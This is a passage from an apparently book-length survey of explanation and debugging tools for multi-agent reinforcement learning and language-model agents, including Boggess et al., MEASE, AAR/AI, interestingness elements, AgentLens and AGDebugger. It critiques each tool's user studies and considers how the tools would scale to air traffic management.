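| Ground robot 2 | Rescue victim | Remove obstacle | – |

The chart shows which robots work together and in what order, but only for one route. On this route the drone fights the fire, although any robot could. The route may also be uncommon. If each of its seven transitions had a probability of 0.8, the robots would follow the whole route in about 21% of runs. A different order of tasks could be more common overall. If four other routes shared that order and each had a probability of 15%, together they would make up 60% of runs, but the program would still choose the single route with 21%.

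Boggess and colleagues call the graph sound because every transition in it matches at least one recorded decision. This guarantee does not cover whole routes, which may join steps from different runs. If the graph omits battery level, for instance, a route could lead from a step that drained a robot's battery to one that only a fully charged robot ever took.

### Asking when, why not and what

Users can ask when agents take an action (e.g. "When does the drone rescue the victim?"), why they do not take it in a particular state, and what they do under certain conditions.

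The program first narrows the search using rules that the designer supplies. It considers only the features about the victim and looks for moves in which the drone and one ground robot carry out a rescue together, since a rescue takes both. It then separates the states in which such a move occurred from the rest.

| Drone detects victim | Ground robot 1 detects victim | Ground robot 2 detects victim | Rescue recorded |
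|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Either | Either | No |

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm finds the shortest logical formula that separates the two groups. Here the formula is that either the drone and ground robot 1 or the drone and ground robot 2 detect the victim. A template turns the formula into a sentence.

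Without the designer's rules, the program's answer was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the obstacle. This answer includes two irrelevant tasks and omits the partner the drone needs. The unfiltered search is also much slower, because the worst-case work roughly triples with each extra yes/no value. With four search-and-rescue robots, it did not finish within an hour, while the filtered search took 31 milliseconds.

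However, when the designer tells the program that a rescue takes two robots, an answer that mentions both robots partly repeats the designer's rule. If the rule wrongly allowed only ground robot 1 to help, the program would count rescues with ground robot 2 as non-rescues and leave them out of the answer.

For a "why not" question, the program compares the user's chosen state with all the states in which the agents took the action, and reports the shortest difference. For example, it might report that the ground robots do not remove the obstacle because neither has detected it. For a "what" question, it reports the most frequent relevant action, such as that when the drone detects the victim, it will most likely rescue them.

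### Checking a plan that the user proposes

These questions concern single states or conditions, but a user may want to know why the robots do not follow a different plan. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) presents a method that checks a proposed sequence of tasks and explains each point where it fails.

Their example has three robots and slightly different tasks. In the original plan, robots 2 and 3 fight the fire, robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle, and robots 1 and 3 rescue the victim. A user proposes that robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle first, that robot 1 then rescues the victim alone, and that robots 2 and 3 fight the fire last. The program writes the proposal as a formula:

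P>0 [ ◇ (obstacle by 1 and 2 ∧ ◇ (victim by 1 ∧ ◇ fire by 2 and 3)) ]

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and P>0 means that the sequence has some chance of happening. A model checker searches the graph for a route that satisfies the formula. If a proposal omits a task, the robots may do it at any time.

If no route fits the proposal, the recordings may have missed one. The program therefore runs the policy again from the states that match the proposal furthest and have the fewest recordings. In the experiments, it made ten extra runs of up to 50 steps each. If the policy followed the proposal in 5% of such runs, ten independent runs would still miss it about 60% of the time. Boggess and colleagues claim only that a rejected proposal is infeasible with high probability given enough runs, and ten seems few.

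The program explains the failures one by one. In every recorded state where the robots have just removed the obstacle, they have already put out the fire, so the program first explains that they must put out the fire before removing the obstacle. It moves the fire task to the front of the plan and checks again. The plan now fails where robot 1 rescues the victim alone, and the program explains that robot 1 needs robot 3's help. The plan passes once the program adds robot 3 to the rescue. The user receives both explanations, and the robots can follow the corrected plan.

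The explanations use words such as "cannot" and "must", but they are based on what the trained robots did. The fire may physically block the obstacle, or the robots may have learned to put the fire out first because this earned a slightly higher reward. The program would produce the same sentence in both cases. A user who could retrain or override the robots would need to know which case applied.

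### When the agents share no clock

The chart and the plan checker both need a record of what all the robots were doing at each moment. Robots that act on their own observations may have no common clock, so the only reliable record is the order in which each robot did its own tasks. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) combines these separate orders into a Hasse diagram. Each node names a task and the robots that did it, and an arrow leads from an earlier task to a later one.

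The program adds one robot's list at a time. Using the lists from the drone example, it would proceed as follows.

| Robot added | Its tasks in order | Change to the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Victim, fire | Adds both tasks, with arrows from the start to the victim and from the victim to the fire |
| Ground robot 1 | Obstacle | Adds the obstacle, with an arrow from the start |
| Ground robot 2 | Victim, obstacle | Adds its name to both tasks and an arrow from the victim to the obstacle |

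Finally, the program deletes redundant arrows. The start now leads to the obstacle through the victim, so the direct arrow from the start to the obstacle is no longer needed.

The finished diagram puts the victim first, followed by the obstacle and the fire in no stated order. The order of these last two matters because the obstacle blocks the way to the fire. The diagram omits it because no robot did both tasks, so neither list could show which came first. The arrow from the victim to the obstacle shows only that ground robot 2 happened to rescue the victim first, which the rules don't require.

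Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram includes all of each robot's tasks and keeps them in the right order. They say an arrow means that one task must come before another, but a diagram of a single episode can show only that it came first in that episode.

To answer "when" questions, the program compares diagrams from many simulated episodes. Tasks with a known order can become "must" conditions, and tasks that no path connects to the task being asked about become "may" conditions. If every episode produced the diagram above, the answer could be that the robots must rescue the victim before the drone fights the fire, and that they may need to remove the obstacle. In fact, they need to remove the obstacle, and the rescue is optional. A "may" condition therefore means that the diagrams don't show the order of the tasks, and it could still be a strict requirement.

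Each diagram covers one episode, while the alternative that Boggess and colleagues tested, a separate graph for each robot, covers 100. For nine robots and seven tasks, an average diagram had 8 nodes and the separate graphs had 534. However, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so showing all of them would take about 800 nodes. Boggess and colleagues suggest using the most frequent diagram to represent future behaviour, but here each diagram occurred only once, so the choice would be arbitrary.

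The "when" answers can also be far too long to be useful. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the answer contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones, compared with 267 conditions in the alternative.

### Correct answers and high ratings

Boggess and colleagues tested their methods on people recruited through university mailing lists, who received bonuses for correct answers. Each participant used the new method and a comparison, in varying order, then rated both on five-point scales for understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, actionability, reliability and trust.

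| Study | People | New method | Comparison | Correct answers, new v. comparison | Scales with significantly higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2022 | 116 | Chart | Animation of the same run | 1.8 v. 0.9 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Questions, 2022 | 116 | Answers using the designer's rules | Answers without them | 5.2 v. 2.3 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Proposed plans, 2023 | 88 | Every failure explained | First failure explained | 3.1 v. 0.6 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
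| Summaries, 2026 | 20 | Task table and ordering rules | Separate graph for each robot | 4.25 v. 3.1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Questions, 2026 | 21 | "Must" and "may" conditions | Merged answers for each robot, without "may" | More correct on all three question types | 7 of 7 |

The differences in correct answers were significant in all five comparisons, using paired t-tests. The results were t(87) = −17.0 for the proposed plans, t(19) = 4.2 for the 2026 summaries, and t(20) = 9.65, 13.23 and 12.05 for the 2026 "when", "why not" and "what" questions, respectively.

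The 2022 tests have an error that makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A paired test on 116 people has 115 degrees of freedom, but Boggess and colleagues report 462 and 1,390. These figures are two less than the total numbers of answers, 464 and 1,392, so they apparently treated several answers from one person as coming from different people. The differences are so large that they would probably still be significant in a correct test.

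The more serious problem is that several comparisons lacked information that participants needed. In the 2023 study, Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could answer their sample question correctly from the explanation of the first failure alone. With the options "yes", "no" and "not sure", random guessing would have averaged 1.33 correct answers out of four. Participants given the comparison scored only 0.6, which suggests that it misled them or left them unsure. One of the 2026 questions asked participants to select every task that could happen next, but the comparison listed only those that were certain to.

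These studies therefore show that people can use facts about cooperation and task order when they have them, but provide little evidence about how best to present those facts. The comparison between the chart and the animation is fairer because both showed the same run. People answered twice as many questions correctly with the chart, but they could look back at it while answering, whereas the animation kept moving.

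The questions also tested understanding of the explanation more than of the agents. In a typical question, participants saw a map and had to say whether, based on the explanation, robot 3 would rescue the victim, so someone who correctly applied a wrong explanation could score full marks.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to their scores. They answered only half as many questions correctly with the animation as with the chart, but rated the two similarly on every scale except completeness. In the 2023 study, completeness ratings did not differ significantly, even though the comparison explanations left out every failure after the first. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants misjudged completeness because they did not know how many failures there were, a weakness that self-ratings of situation awareness share.

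The 2023 ratings are also weaker than the table implies. For understanding and detail, the reported test statistic is Z = −1.6, or a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, so only satisfaction and actionability would count as significant by the usual standard. Before rating the two methods, participants in the 2026 summary study learned how many questions they had answered correctly. They still rated the methods similarly on six of the seven scales.

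### Extracting a strategy from StarCraft

The methods described so far need a list of tasks that agents complete. In a StarCraft battle, units mostly move and shoot, and a sequence of these actions may form a strategy that nobody defined in advance. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) extracts these strategies from recordings of joint actions.

MEASE first stores the recordings in a type of neural network that groups similar patterns. One layer stores events (which agents took which actions and when), and the next stores whole episodes. A similarity threshold determines whether a new recording joins an existing group or starts a new one. For a task in which four tanks travel to one target and fight four enemies, the network reduced 37,647 events to 8,012 event patterns and 48 episode patterns.

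The program then divides an episode into time intervals and averages the events in each. It keeps an action only if at least two agents chose it, and merges identical consecutive intervals. For the four-tank task, the program produced the following strategy, to which Wai and colleagues added the interpretations.

| Time steps | Actions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | West | Move away from enemies |
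| 4–6 | South and north | Spread out |
| 7–9 | West | Move away from enemies |
| 10–12 | East | Advance |
| 13–30 | Attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn | Concentrate fire on one enemy at a time |

The two-agent rule keeps the summary short but deletes anything a single tank does alone, such as drawing enemy fire. The stored actions also record how many tanks went each way, but not which ones.

Wai and colleagues tested the strategy by making the tanks follow it. Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes, the tanks won 93.2% of battles, compared with 93.7% under the original policy. Changing the actions at step 4 lowered the win rate to 88.1%, and changing those at step 8 lowered it to 69.9%. Without the spreading moves, the tanks won only 19.8%. Because these tests measured the effect of changing the actions, they are good evidence that the summary captured actions that mattered.

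The test suits this task particularly well because the task has little randomness, according to Wai and colleagues, so a fixed timetable can work repeatedly. They also extracted strategies from a task where three agents balance a ball on a platform, with objects in random positions, but they report no similar test for it. The StarCraft strategy contains times but no conditions, so readers cannot tell from it what the tanks would do if the enemies approached from another side. Wai and colleagues leave adding information about the situation to future work.

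Their user study measured only opinions, and participants did not have to predict an action or answer a factual question. Thirty-one people watched ten battles, first without explanations and then with them, and rated six statements from 1 to 5. The median scores for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0. One statement was that the explanation contained accurate information, but viewers could check this only against the video, not against the policy.

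The same is true of the 2024 predecessor, in which Wai and colleagues divided a 254-step battle into 60 intervals, merged intervals, and described the battle in 26 lines. They report overall agreement of 86.67% on the quality of explanations for a simple battle and 83.33% for a longer mission with eight intermediate targets. They base their conclusion that people could understand the strategies on these ratings.

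### Pictures against text

PolicyExplainer compares visual and written explanations, though only for single agents. Mishra and colleagues fit a decision tree to the agent's complete policy with at least 99% fidelity. They could let the tree memorise the policy because they had every state in advance and did not need it to handle new ones.

To answer "why", the program shows the tree's path for the state. For "why not", it finds the most similar state in which the agent takes the other action and shows the two paths together. For "when", it shows the three paths that cover the most states. It draws each feature as a horizontal line and uses a coloured band to connect the values that lead to an action. In one invented scenario, a user wonders why a robot that can carry two boxes collects only one at a time. The "when" answer shows that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing.

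The controlled study of PolicyExplainer involved ten computer science graduate students, none of them experts in reinforcement learning. Three researchers in HIV and vaccinology reviewed the system separately. The study compared PolicyExplainer with a text system that listed every condition under which the agent took an action, which could produce very long sentences. PolicyExplainer limited "when" answers to three conditions and also offered overviews of the states and the agent's path. Its advantage in trust and understanding may therefore come from showing less, or from the extra views, rather than from using pictures. A text system limited to the same three conditions would have been a better comparison.

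The study cannot show whether pictures help people understand cooperation, because none of its tasks included a second agent. The method would also need changes for several agents, because their combined states soon become too numerous to list in advance. The most similar state for a "why not" answer might also differ only in another agent's position. As with flight C, the answer would then not show whether that agent could have chosen differently.

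### Three robots and 6,700 flights

User studies have tested these methods on much smaller teams of agents than computational experiments have. The published screens from the 2022 and 2023 studies show three robots, the "when" questions in 2026 involved four agents and four tasks, and the people who rated MEASE watched four tanks.

The 2022 method answered a "when" question about 19 warehouse robots in 3.9 seconds. The 2023 method handled nine agents and five tasks, although it took 127 seconds to explain an infeasible plan. The 2026 method handled nine agents with nine tasks and four agents with 19 tasks. None of these results shows that a person could follow the output. A chart for 19 robots has 19 rows, and readers would have to find the robots that share a task.

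Air traffic would cause problems when the graph was built, before anyone had to read a chart. With six yes/no features for each of 6,700 flights, a combined state would contain 40,200 values and would almost never recur. Each simulated day would form its own route through the graph, so the "most probable" route would be meaningless. Flights also do not complete shared tasks as robots do, so a designer would have to invent an equivalent, such as clearing a hotspot.

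Restricting the summary to one sector would make it smaller. Boggess and colleagues let users select agents and tasks before building a diagram. But 45 flights with two features each would still have 90 values, and a "when" question would take around 3^90 steps in the worst case. The actual work might be far less, as it was for the 19 robots. The selection could also leave out the explanation the user needs, such as C's delay when the question is about D.

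## How does a reviewer find the decisions that matter in a long record?

A summary of a joint policy describes what agents usually do, but a reviewer often wants to find the one decision that went wrong. Checking every decision is rarely possible. At ten seconds per decision, reviewing one TAPAS day could take up to 2,680 hours. MIXTAPE can play two episodes side by side, but the reviewer still has to know which moments to watch.

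A reviewer can follow a procedure for narrowing the search, or a program can pick out the decisions to review. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on games.

### After-Action Review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review in the 1970s to assess soldiers' decisions. Participants compare what was supposed to happen with what happened, and work out why the two differ. A team at Oregon State University adapted the method for learned agents. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) argues that without a rigorous process, two people may judge the same agent differently just because they assessed it in different ways.

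*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) sets out the seven steps of the adapted review. A facilitator defines the domain and explains the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the reviewer identifies what happened, describes why, and records what they learned. At the end, the reviewer draws lessons from all the decisions together.

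Reviewers write down what they expect the agent to do before they see its action. This makes surprises easier to notice, since people can usually find a reason for an action they have already seen.

In the team's early studies, the researchers chose faulty decisions for reviewers to examine. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021), in *Why did my AI Agent Lose?*, redesigned the interface so that reviewers could find such decisions themselves. The new interface applies the review at three levels.

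| Level | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | Charts of the whole game | Which decisions deserve a closer look, and why |
| Decision | A replay, and a comparison of what the agent predicted with what happened | What the agent should do next, then what it did |
| Explanation | The possible futures that the agent considered | Where its reasoning seems wrong, and what to change |

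### A lost game of StarCraft

The team tested its ideas on Tug-of-War, a custom game built with the StarCraft II engine. Two AI players fight in an upper and a lower lane, and each has a base in both. At up to 40 decision points, 30 seconds apart, they buy buildings that produce troops or raise income. The troops then march and fight automatically. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If all four bases survive to the end of the game, the player with the weakest base loses.

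The agent chooses its purchases by building a tree of possible futures with three neural networks. The first ranks the available actions, and the agent keeps its own best 20 and the opponent's best 10. The second, the transition function, predicts the state that would follow from each of these 200 pairs of actions. The agent then looks one step further in the same way, with fewer actions. The third network, the leaf evaluation function, estimates the chance of winning from each state at the end of the tree. The agent then works back up the tree, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that hurts the agent most.

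The tree comes from the agent's own calculation, so it is not subject to the doubts about fidelity that apply to the TAPAS mimic. But it shows only what the three networks output, not how they computed it.

Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate the interface with an imaginary reviewer, Jane, who knows StarCraft but has no training in AI. The faults in this scenario come from their trained agent, but no real person carried out the review.

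Jane starts with the charts, which show that the health of the agent's lower base drops suddenly from decision 13 and that the enemy begins to gain an advantage in that lane at around decision 11. She opens decision 11 and finds that the agent had predicted the enemy would buy one Immortal, a type of soldier, in the lower lane. The enemy bought nine Marines there instead.

Jane predicts that the agent will respond in the lower lane, but at decision 12 it buys in the upper lane. In the tree, most of the agent's options have an estimated 98% to 99% chance of winning, including many in the lower lane. She concludes that the agent underestimated the threat and recommends more training for situations where it is strong in one lane and the enemy has a small advantage in the other.

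Her conclusion is plausible but untested. The scores were so close that the agent barely distinguished between the lanes, so she can learn more from its low confidence than from the lane it chose. Only a rerun from decision 12, with a purchase in the lower lane, could show whether the choice caused the defeat.

Jane then uses a chart of the agent's predicted chances of winning to find decision 13, where the predictions begin to swing wildly. The agent has little money and few options. It rates the first option 98.7% likely to win and the second 0.5%, though the only difference is that the first includes one more Marine, the weakest unit in the game. Jane reports that the transition function seems too sensitive to buying Marines.

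The oddity is real, but the transition function may not be responsible. If the transition function predicted almost the same state for both purchases, the leaf evaluation function would be at fault, because it gave those states opposite chances of winning. Khanna and colleagues attribute a very similar case to the leaf evaluation function. In that case, the agent's chance of winning was over 99% if it bought one Marine and 0.1% if it bought two. Jane could check by comparing the predicted states in the tree. Without that check, a developer who relied on her report could examine the wrong network.

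### Does the procedure help people find faults?

Khanna and colleagues tested the review process in a controlled experiment with 65 people who had played similar games but never taken a course in AI. All of them watched the agent lose a game and used the same explanation tree to look for problems in its reasoning. The 33 who followed the review process answered more questions about each action, could label the problems they found, and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. The other 32 searched in any order they liked.

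The tree contained ten known faults, five at decision 8 and five at decision 15. Recall is the share of these faults that a person found, and precision is the credit a person earned per problem reported.

| Average per person | With the review process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

All three differences are significant, although the difference in precision only just is (p = 0.046). People who followed the process found the equivalent of 2.3 faults out of ten, against 0.8 for the others, so their average recall was about three times as high. More of them also found each fault. Khanna and colleagues write that people who followed the process were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability.

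The low precision looks worse than it is because the researchers gave credit only once for several reports of the same fault, and none for sensible criticisms that were not on their list. Even so, people using the process missed more than three-quarters of the faults in sessions of about two hours.

It is also unclear which part of the process helped. People who followed it spent significantly more time on both decisions, and the rule about finishing each row would make anyone search more thoroughly. A comparison group with the same rule and the same time, but without the extra questions, would show whether the questions themselves helped. Labels may also have helped, since people who named problems after concepts from the game, AI or arithmetic tended to score higher, but this may be because better reviewers write better labels.

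The larger gap is that the experiment didn't test whether people could find the decisions that matter. The researchers chose both decisions, showed only five of the agent's 20 candidate actions at each, and exaggerated some faults that people had rarely noticed in pilot tests. The experiment therefore supports only the review of a decision that somebody has already found. The episode level was meant to help people find decisions, but the only evidence for this is Jane's imaginary review.

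In a case study in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), five experts who had designed or built an agent used a similar search on real games that it had lost. One sign they used was a sharp drop in the agent's expected chance of winning. They found, among other things, that the agent needed more training in situations where its bases were nearly destroyed. These had become rare late in training because the agent usually won. Starting from defeats saves time, but it misses faults in games that the agent won. In air traffic, where there are no defeats, a reviewer might start from the remaining hotspots or the longest delays.

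### How much explanation to show

Once a reviewer has opened a decision, the display can still show too much. The Oregon State team had examined this problem earlier in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), part of a series of studies. In that study, 124 people with no background in AI watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of a map. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did.

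Afterwards, some participants saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. The program computed these maps by altering an object, such as by turning an enemy into a friend, and measuring how much the output changed. Others saw reward bars, a form of reward decomposition with parts such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

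At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (F(1,59) = 8.37, p = 0.005).

This does not prove that people need both reward bars and saliency maps. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the difference was significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not (p = 0.086). The bars may have accounted for most of the benefit, and groups of about 31 may have been too small to show it.

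Adding explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's next action. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group, which had none, predicted best. People with both also took longer than the time added by each explanation alone would suggest, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly. Showing explanations only on request would spare people the ones they do not need.

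The explanations also helped people notice different things. The agent's values included large penalties for harming friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these penalties during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. Only eight people noticed this fault, and all of them had seen reward bars. Most people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps. A reviewer who looks at only one kind of explanation may therefore miss a class of faults.

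### Letting a program pick the moments

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes a program that searches an agent's history for "interestingness elements", which are statistical signs that a moment may be informative, and makes short video clips of those moments.

| Element | How the program finds it | What it may show |
|---|---|---|
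| Frequent and infrequent situations | Counts visits to each state | Routine behaviour, or gaps in experience |
| Certain and uncertain decisions | Measures how evenly the agent spread its choices in a state | What it has learned well, or where it may need help |
| Maxima and minima | Finds states valued at least as high, or as low, as every state that can follow | Goals and difficulties |
| Sequences | Finds a likely path from a minimum to a maximum | How the agent gets out of trouble |

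For uncertainty, the program uses the evenness of the agent's choices:

evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

Here pᵢ is the share of visits on which the agent took action *i*, and N is the number of actions. With four actions and 100 visits, the evenness is 1 if the agent took each action 25 times, and 0.12 if it took one action 97 times and the others once each.

Sequeira and Gervasio collected these counts during training as well as testing. A state can therefore look uncertain because the agent experimented there early on, even if it later settled on one action.

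They tested the clips on Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. One agent played well. Another saw cars from too far away and was overcautious. The third received such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never tried to cross it. In 2,000 test games, this agent never reached the far bank or the second level.

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person watched six of 11 types of summary, which showed clips of all three agents side by side. Most summaries contained four clips of about five seconds each. Participants believed the players were human, and judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels, and whether it needed help.

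For a selection of summaries, the table shows how much the answers about practice differed from where the agents lost lives. A score of 0 means the two distributions match, and 1 means they are as different as possible.

| Clips shown | Good agent | Overcautious agent | Agent that avoids water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
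| Maxima and minima | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Frequent and infrequent situations | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One clip of each element | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| One sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The mixture of frequent and infrequent situations did best, but no type of summary worked for every agent and every question. People who saw only clips of frequent situations judged almost perfectly how far the agents would get relative to one another, but were badly misled about which agents needed help. Showing only successes or only failures gave a distorted picture. Surprisingly, showing one clip of each element also did poorly and left people the least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety confused people.

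The last column probably understates how well the clips worked. The third agent's real problem was the river, but it never died there because it never went in. Cars hit it while it waited on the grass. The researchers used deaths in each region as the correct answer, so a viewer who rightly said that the agent needed practice on the river would have been marked wrong.

The method would need changes for air traffic. A Frogger state has four features with six possible values each, so there are at most 1,296 states, and the agent visits many of them repeatedly. Flights have far more inputs, and two flights will seldom be in exactly the same state, so counting visits would label nearly every state as rare. A program could instead rank decisions by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, which Sequeira and Gervasio describe as the basis of an earlier method, HIGHLIGHTS. A large gap means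 that the agent's estimated future reward depends heavily on which action it takes.

But ranking decisions by the gap would miss the ones that matter to other agents. TAPAS does not reward flight C for sparing flight D a delay, so C's values could be nearly equal for every option, and the program would rank C's decision near the bottom of the list.

Reviewers can also explore the record themselves instead of relying on automatic selection. *ASQ-IT* (2023) compared an interactive explanation tool with HIGHLIGHTS by asking 13 people to find faults in simulated driving agents, one of which tried to collide with other cars. With groups of eight and five, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference.

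In each of these studies, people reviewed one learned agent. The StarCraft player can fill two lanes with troops, but a single learner makes every purchase and the troops follow fixed rules. None of the reviewers had to work out which of several learners was responsible.

### Records made of messages

Language-model agents create that problem in a different form. Each uses a large language model to decide what to do, then acts by sending messages or calling tools such as a web browser. Developers train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning. The record is mostly text, so a person can read any single step without a decision tree, but the record soon grows long.

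*AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a display for such records and demonstrates it on Reverie, a simulated town with 25 agents. A language model first writes a short description of what an agent is doing at each moment. Another model turns each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar lists. The program then searches for moments when the meaning changes.

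To do this, it slides two neighbouring windows along the agent's timeline and measures how mixed their contents are. The cost of a window with *n* moments is

cost = n − (sum of the similarities between all pairs of moments) / n

The sum includes each pair of moments in both orders and each moment paired with itself. The score for a possible boundary is the cost of the two windows joined into one, minus the sum of their separate costs.

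Suppose an agent sleeps for three moments and then writes for three, with a similarity of 1 between moments of the same activity and 0 otherwise. Each window covers two moments. At the true boundary, the combined cost is 4 − 8/4 = 2 and each separate cost is 0, so the score is 2. One moment earlier, the combined cost is 1.5 and the separate costs are 0 and 1, so the score falls to 0.5. The program puts boundaries where the score peaks.

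In one example, it divided a writer's morning of 4,000 moments into five segments, such as "sleep and plan". It then divided a long stretch of writing into five finer stages, including gathering ideas and brainstorming. Users zoom in to see these finer stages, so they can start with a few labels and work down to single operations.

The method is designed to ignore brief changes, and it labels each segment by the moment it starts. This works well for a morning of writing. But if the agent made one odd decision in the middle of a segment and then carried on, the label would not show it, and a reviewer would have little reason to zoom in.

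The main display draws each agent as a coloured curve that moves up or down as the agent changes location, and shades the areas where agents interact. Clicking on a curve opens the agent's operations at that moment, including the text the language model received before making a decision. A third view shows the same moment in the simulated town.

Lu and colleagues trace causes in two ways. If the log records which memory an agent retrieved, the program links the decision to the source of that memory. Otherwise, it compares the text of each operation with that of earlier ones and marks any that are similar enough as possible causes. Similar text is weak evidence of influence, since two agents that both talk about coffee every morning would produce many such links.

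In the first scenario, a user tells one agent, Isabella, to organise a Valentine's Day party, then searches all the agents' memories for the word "party". Ayesha mentions the party to John, although nobody had put it into her settings. The program links her decision to an earlier conversation in which Isabella invited her to help. The user can read that conversation, which makes the link more convincing than the similarity score alone would.

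In the second scenario, Sam learns about the party without talking to anyone. The display shows that he was in the room while Isabella and another agent, Giorgio, discussed it, so he had overheard them. According to the text sent to Sam's language model, he was Isabella's friend but did not know Giorgio well. This may explain why he did not join in, but to show that it did, a reviewer would have to remove the sentence about Giorgio and rerun the decision.

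Lu and colleagues also gathered feedback from 14 people and conclude that the system helps users analyse agents' behaviour. The two scenarios show more clearly what the system can do, but in the first, the user had planted the message and knew which word to search for. Someone investigating an unexpected event would not have that advantage.

### Rewinding and editing a run

AGDebugger lets a reviewer change the record and run the agents again. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues designed it after interviewing five developers at Microsoft (*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2025). The developers said a single task might produce 50 to 100 messages or more, which they had to read in one long text file. If they changed something, they had to start the whole task again.

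The tool saves the state of every agent before it processes each message. The user can test an idea by going back to a message, editing it and resuming from there. The display keeps both versions and shows each run as a column of small rectangles, one per message. A new column begins at the point of the edit, so the user can see where the runs diverge. Colours show who sent or received each message, and clicking a rectangle opens the text.

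The saved states are approximate. For an agent that browses the web, the tool stores the page address and the position on the page, but it cannot fully restore the state of the page or the website. A rerun may therefore differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Epperson and colleagues studied the tool with 14 people who had experience with language models. The team of five agents included one that planned the work and one that searched the web. In one task, the agents had to find how many times a particular baseball player batted in 1977. They exchanged 71 messages, containing 6,368 words, and gave the wrong answer.

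In the first part, six people looked for errors in two failed runs, using AGDebugger for one and a version without resets or the overview for the other. They described the errors equally well with both, although five of the six preferred the full tool. On average, they read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before trying an edit. Resets and the overview apparently didn't shorten the reading much, at least in a first session.

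In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer, and two succeeded. Participants rated the message resets 4.9 out of 5 on average and said that trying small changes helped them understand the agents. Participants mostly made instructions more specific, simplified them, or changed the plan. In the baseball task, for example, the planning agent had often failed to tell the web agent to sort the table of statistics first.

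The contrast between the ratings and the results does not mean that the tool failed. Steering the team to a correct answer is harder than finding out why it went wrong, and the second part of the study had no comparison group. But that part provides no evidence that people diagnosed the errors correctly, because the researchers had already told them what the errors were.

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a run that succeeds after an edit might also have succeeded without it. If an unedited rerun had a 20% chance of success, someone who tried five useless edits would still see at least one success 67% of the time. Epperson and colleagues list how to tell whether an edit had an effect as an open problem. As with reruns in a simulator, repeating both the edited and unedited runs would help but would take longer.

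### When the record has 70,000 messages

Much larger records already exist. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If these were as long as the messages in the baseball task, about 90 words each, they would contain about 6.3 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 420 hours to read them.

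Neither display, as published, could show this record clearly. On a screen 1,080 pixels high, AgentLens would have less than one row of pixels for each of 1,200 curves. AGDebugger would need at least 65 columns to show a single run, even if each message were one pixel high. Both would first have to group agents or messages.

Rerunning would be harder too. Changing one early message could alter thousands of later ones, and with so many agents responding at random, two unedited runs might differ from each other almost as much as from an edited one. AgentLens's keyword search would still work at this size, but only for investigators who already knew what the agents had discussed.

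## What happened when air traffic staff used these tools?

TAPAS tested its displays on working air traffic staff, whereas many of the studies described so far relied on students or volunteers. Staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation provider, took part in two trials run by CRIDA, a research centre in Madrid. In the first, they planned the next day's traffic. In the second, held several months later, controllers kept simulated aircraft apart in real time. Valle and colleagues report both trials, and Kravaris and colleagues give a separate account of the first.

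Participants generally approved of the displays, but they used the explanations much less once they had learned how the system worked.

### Who acts at each level

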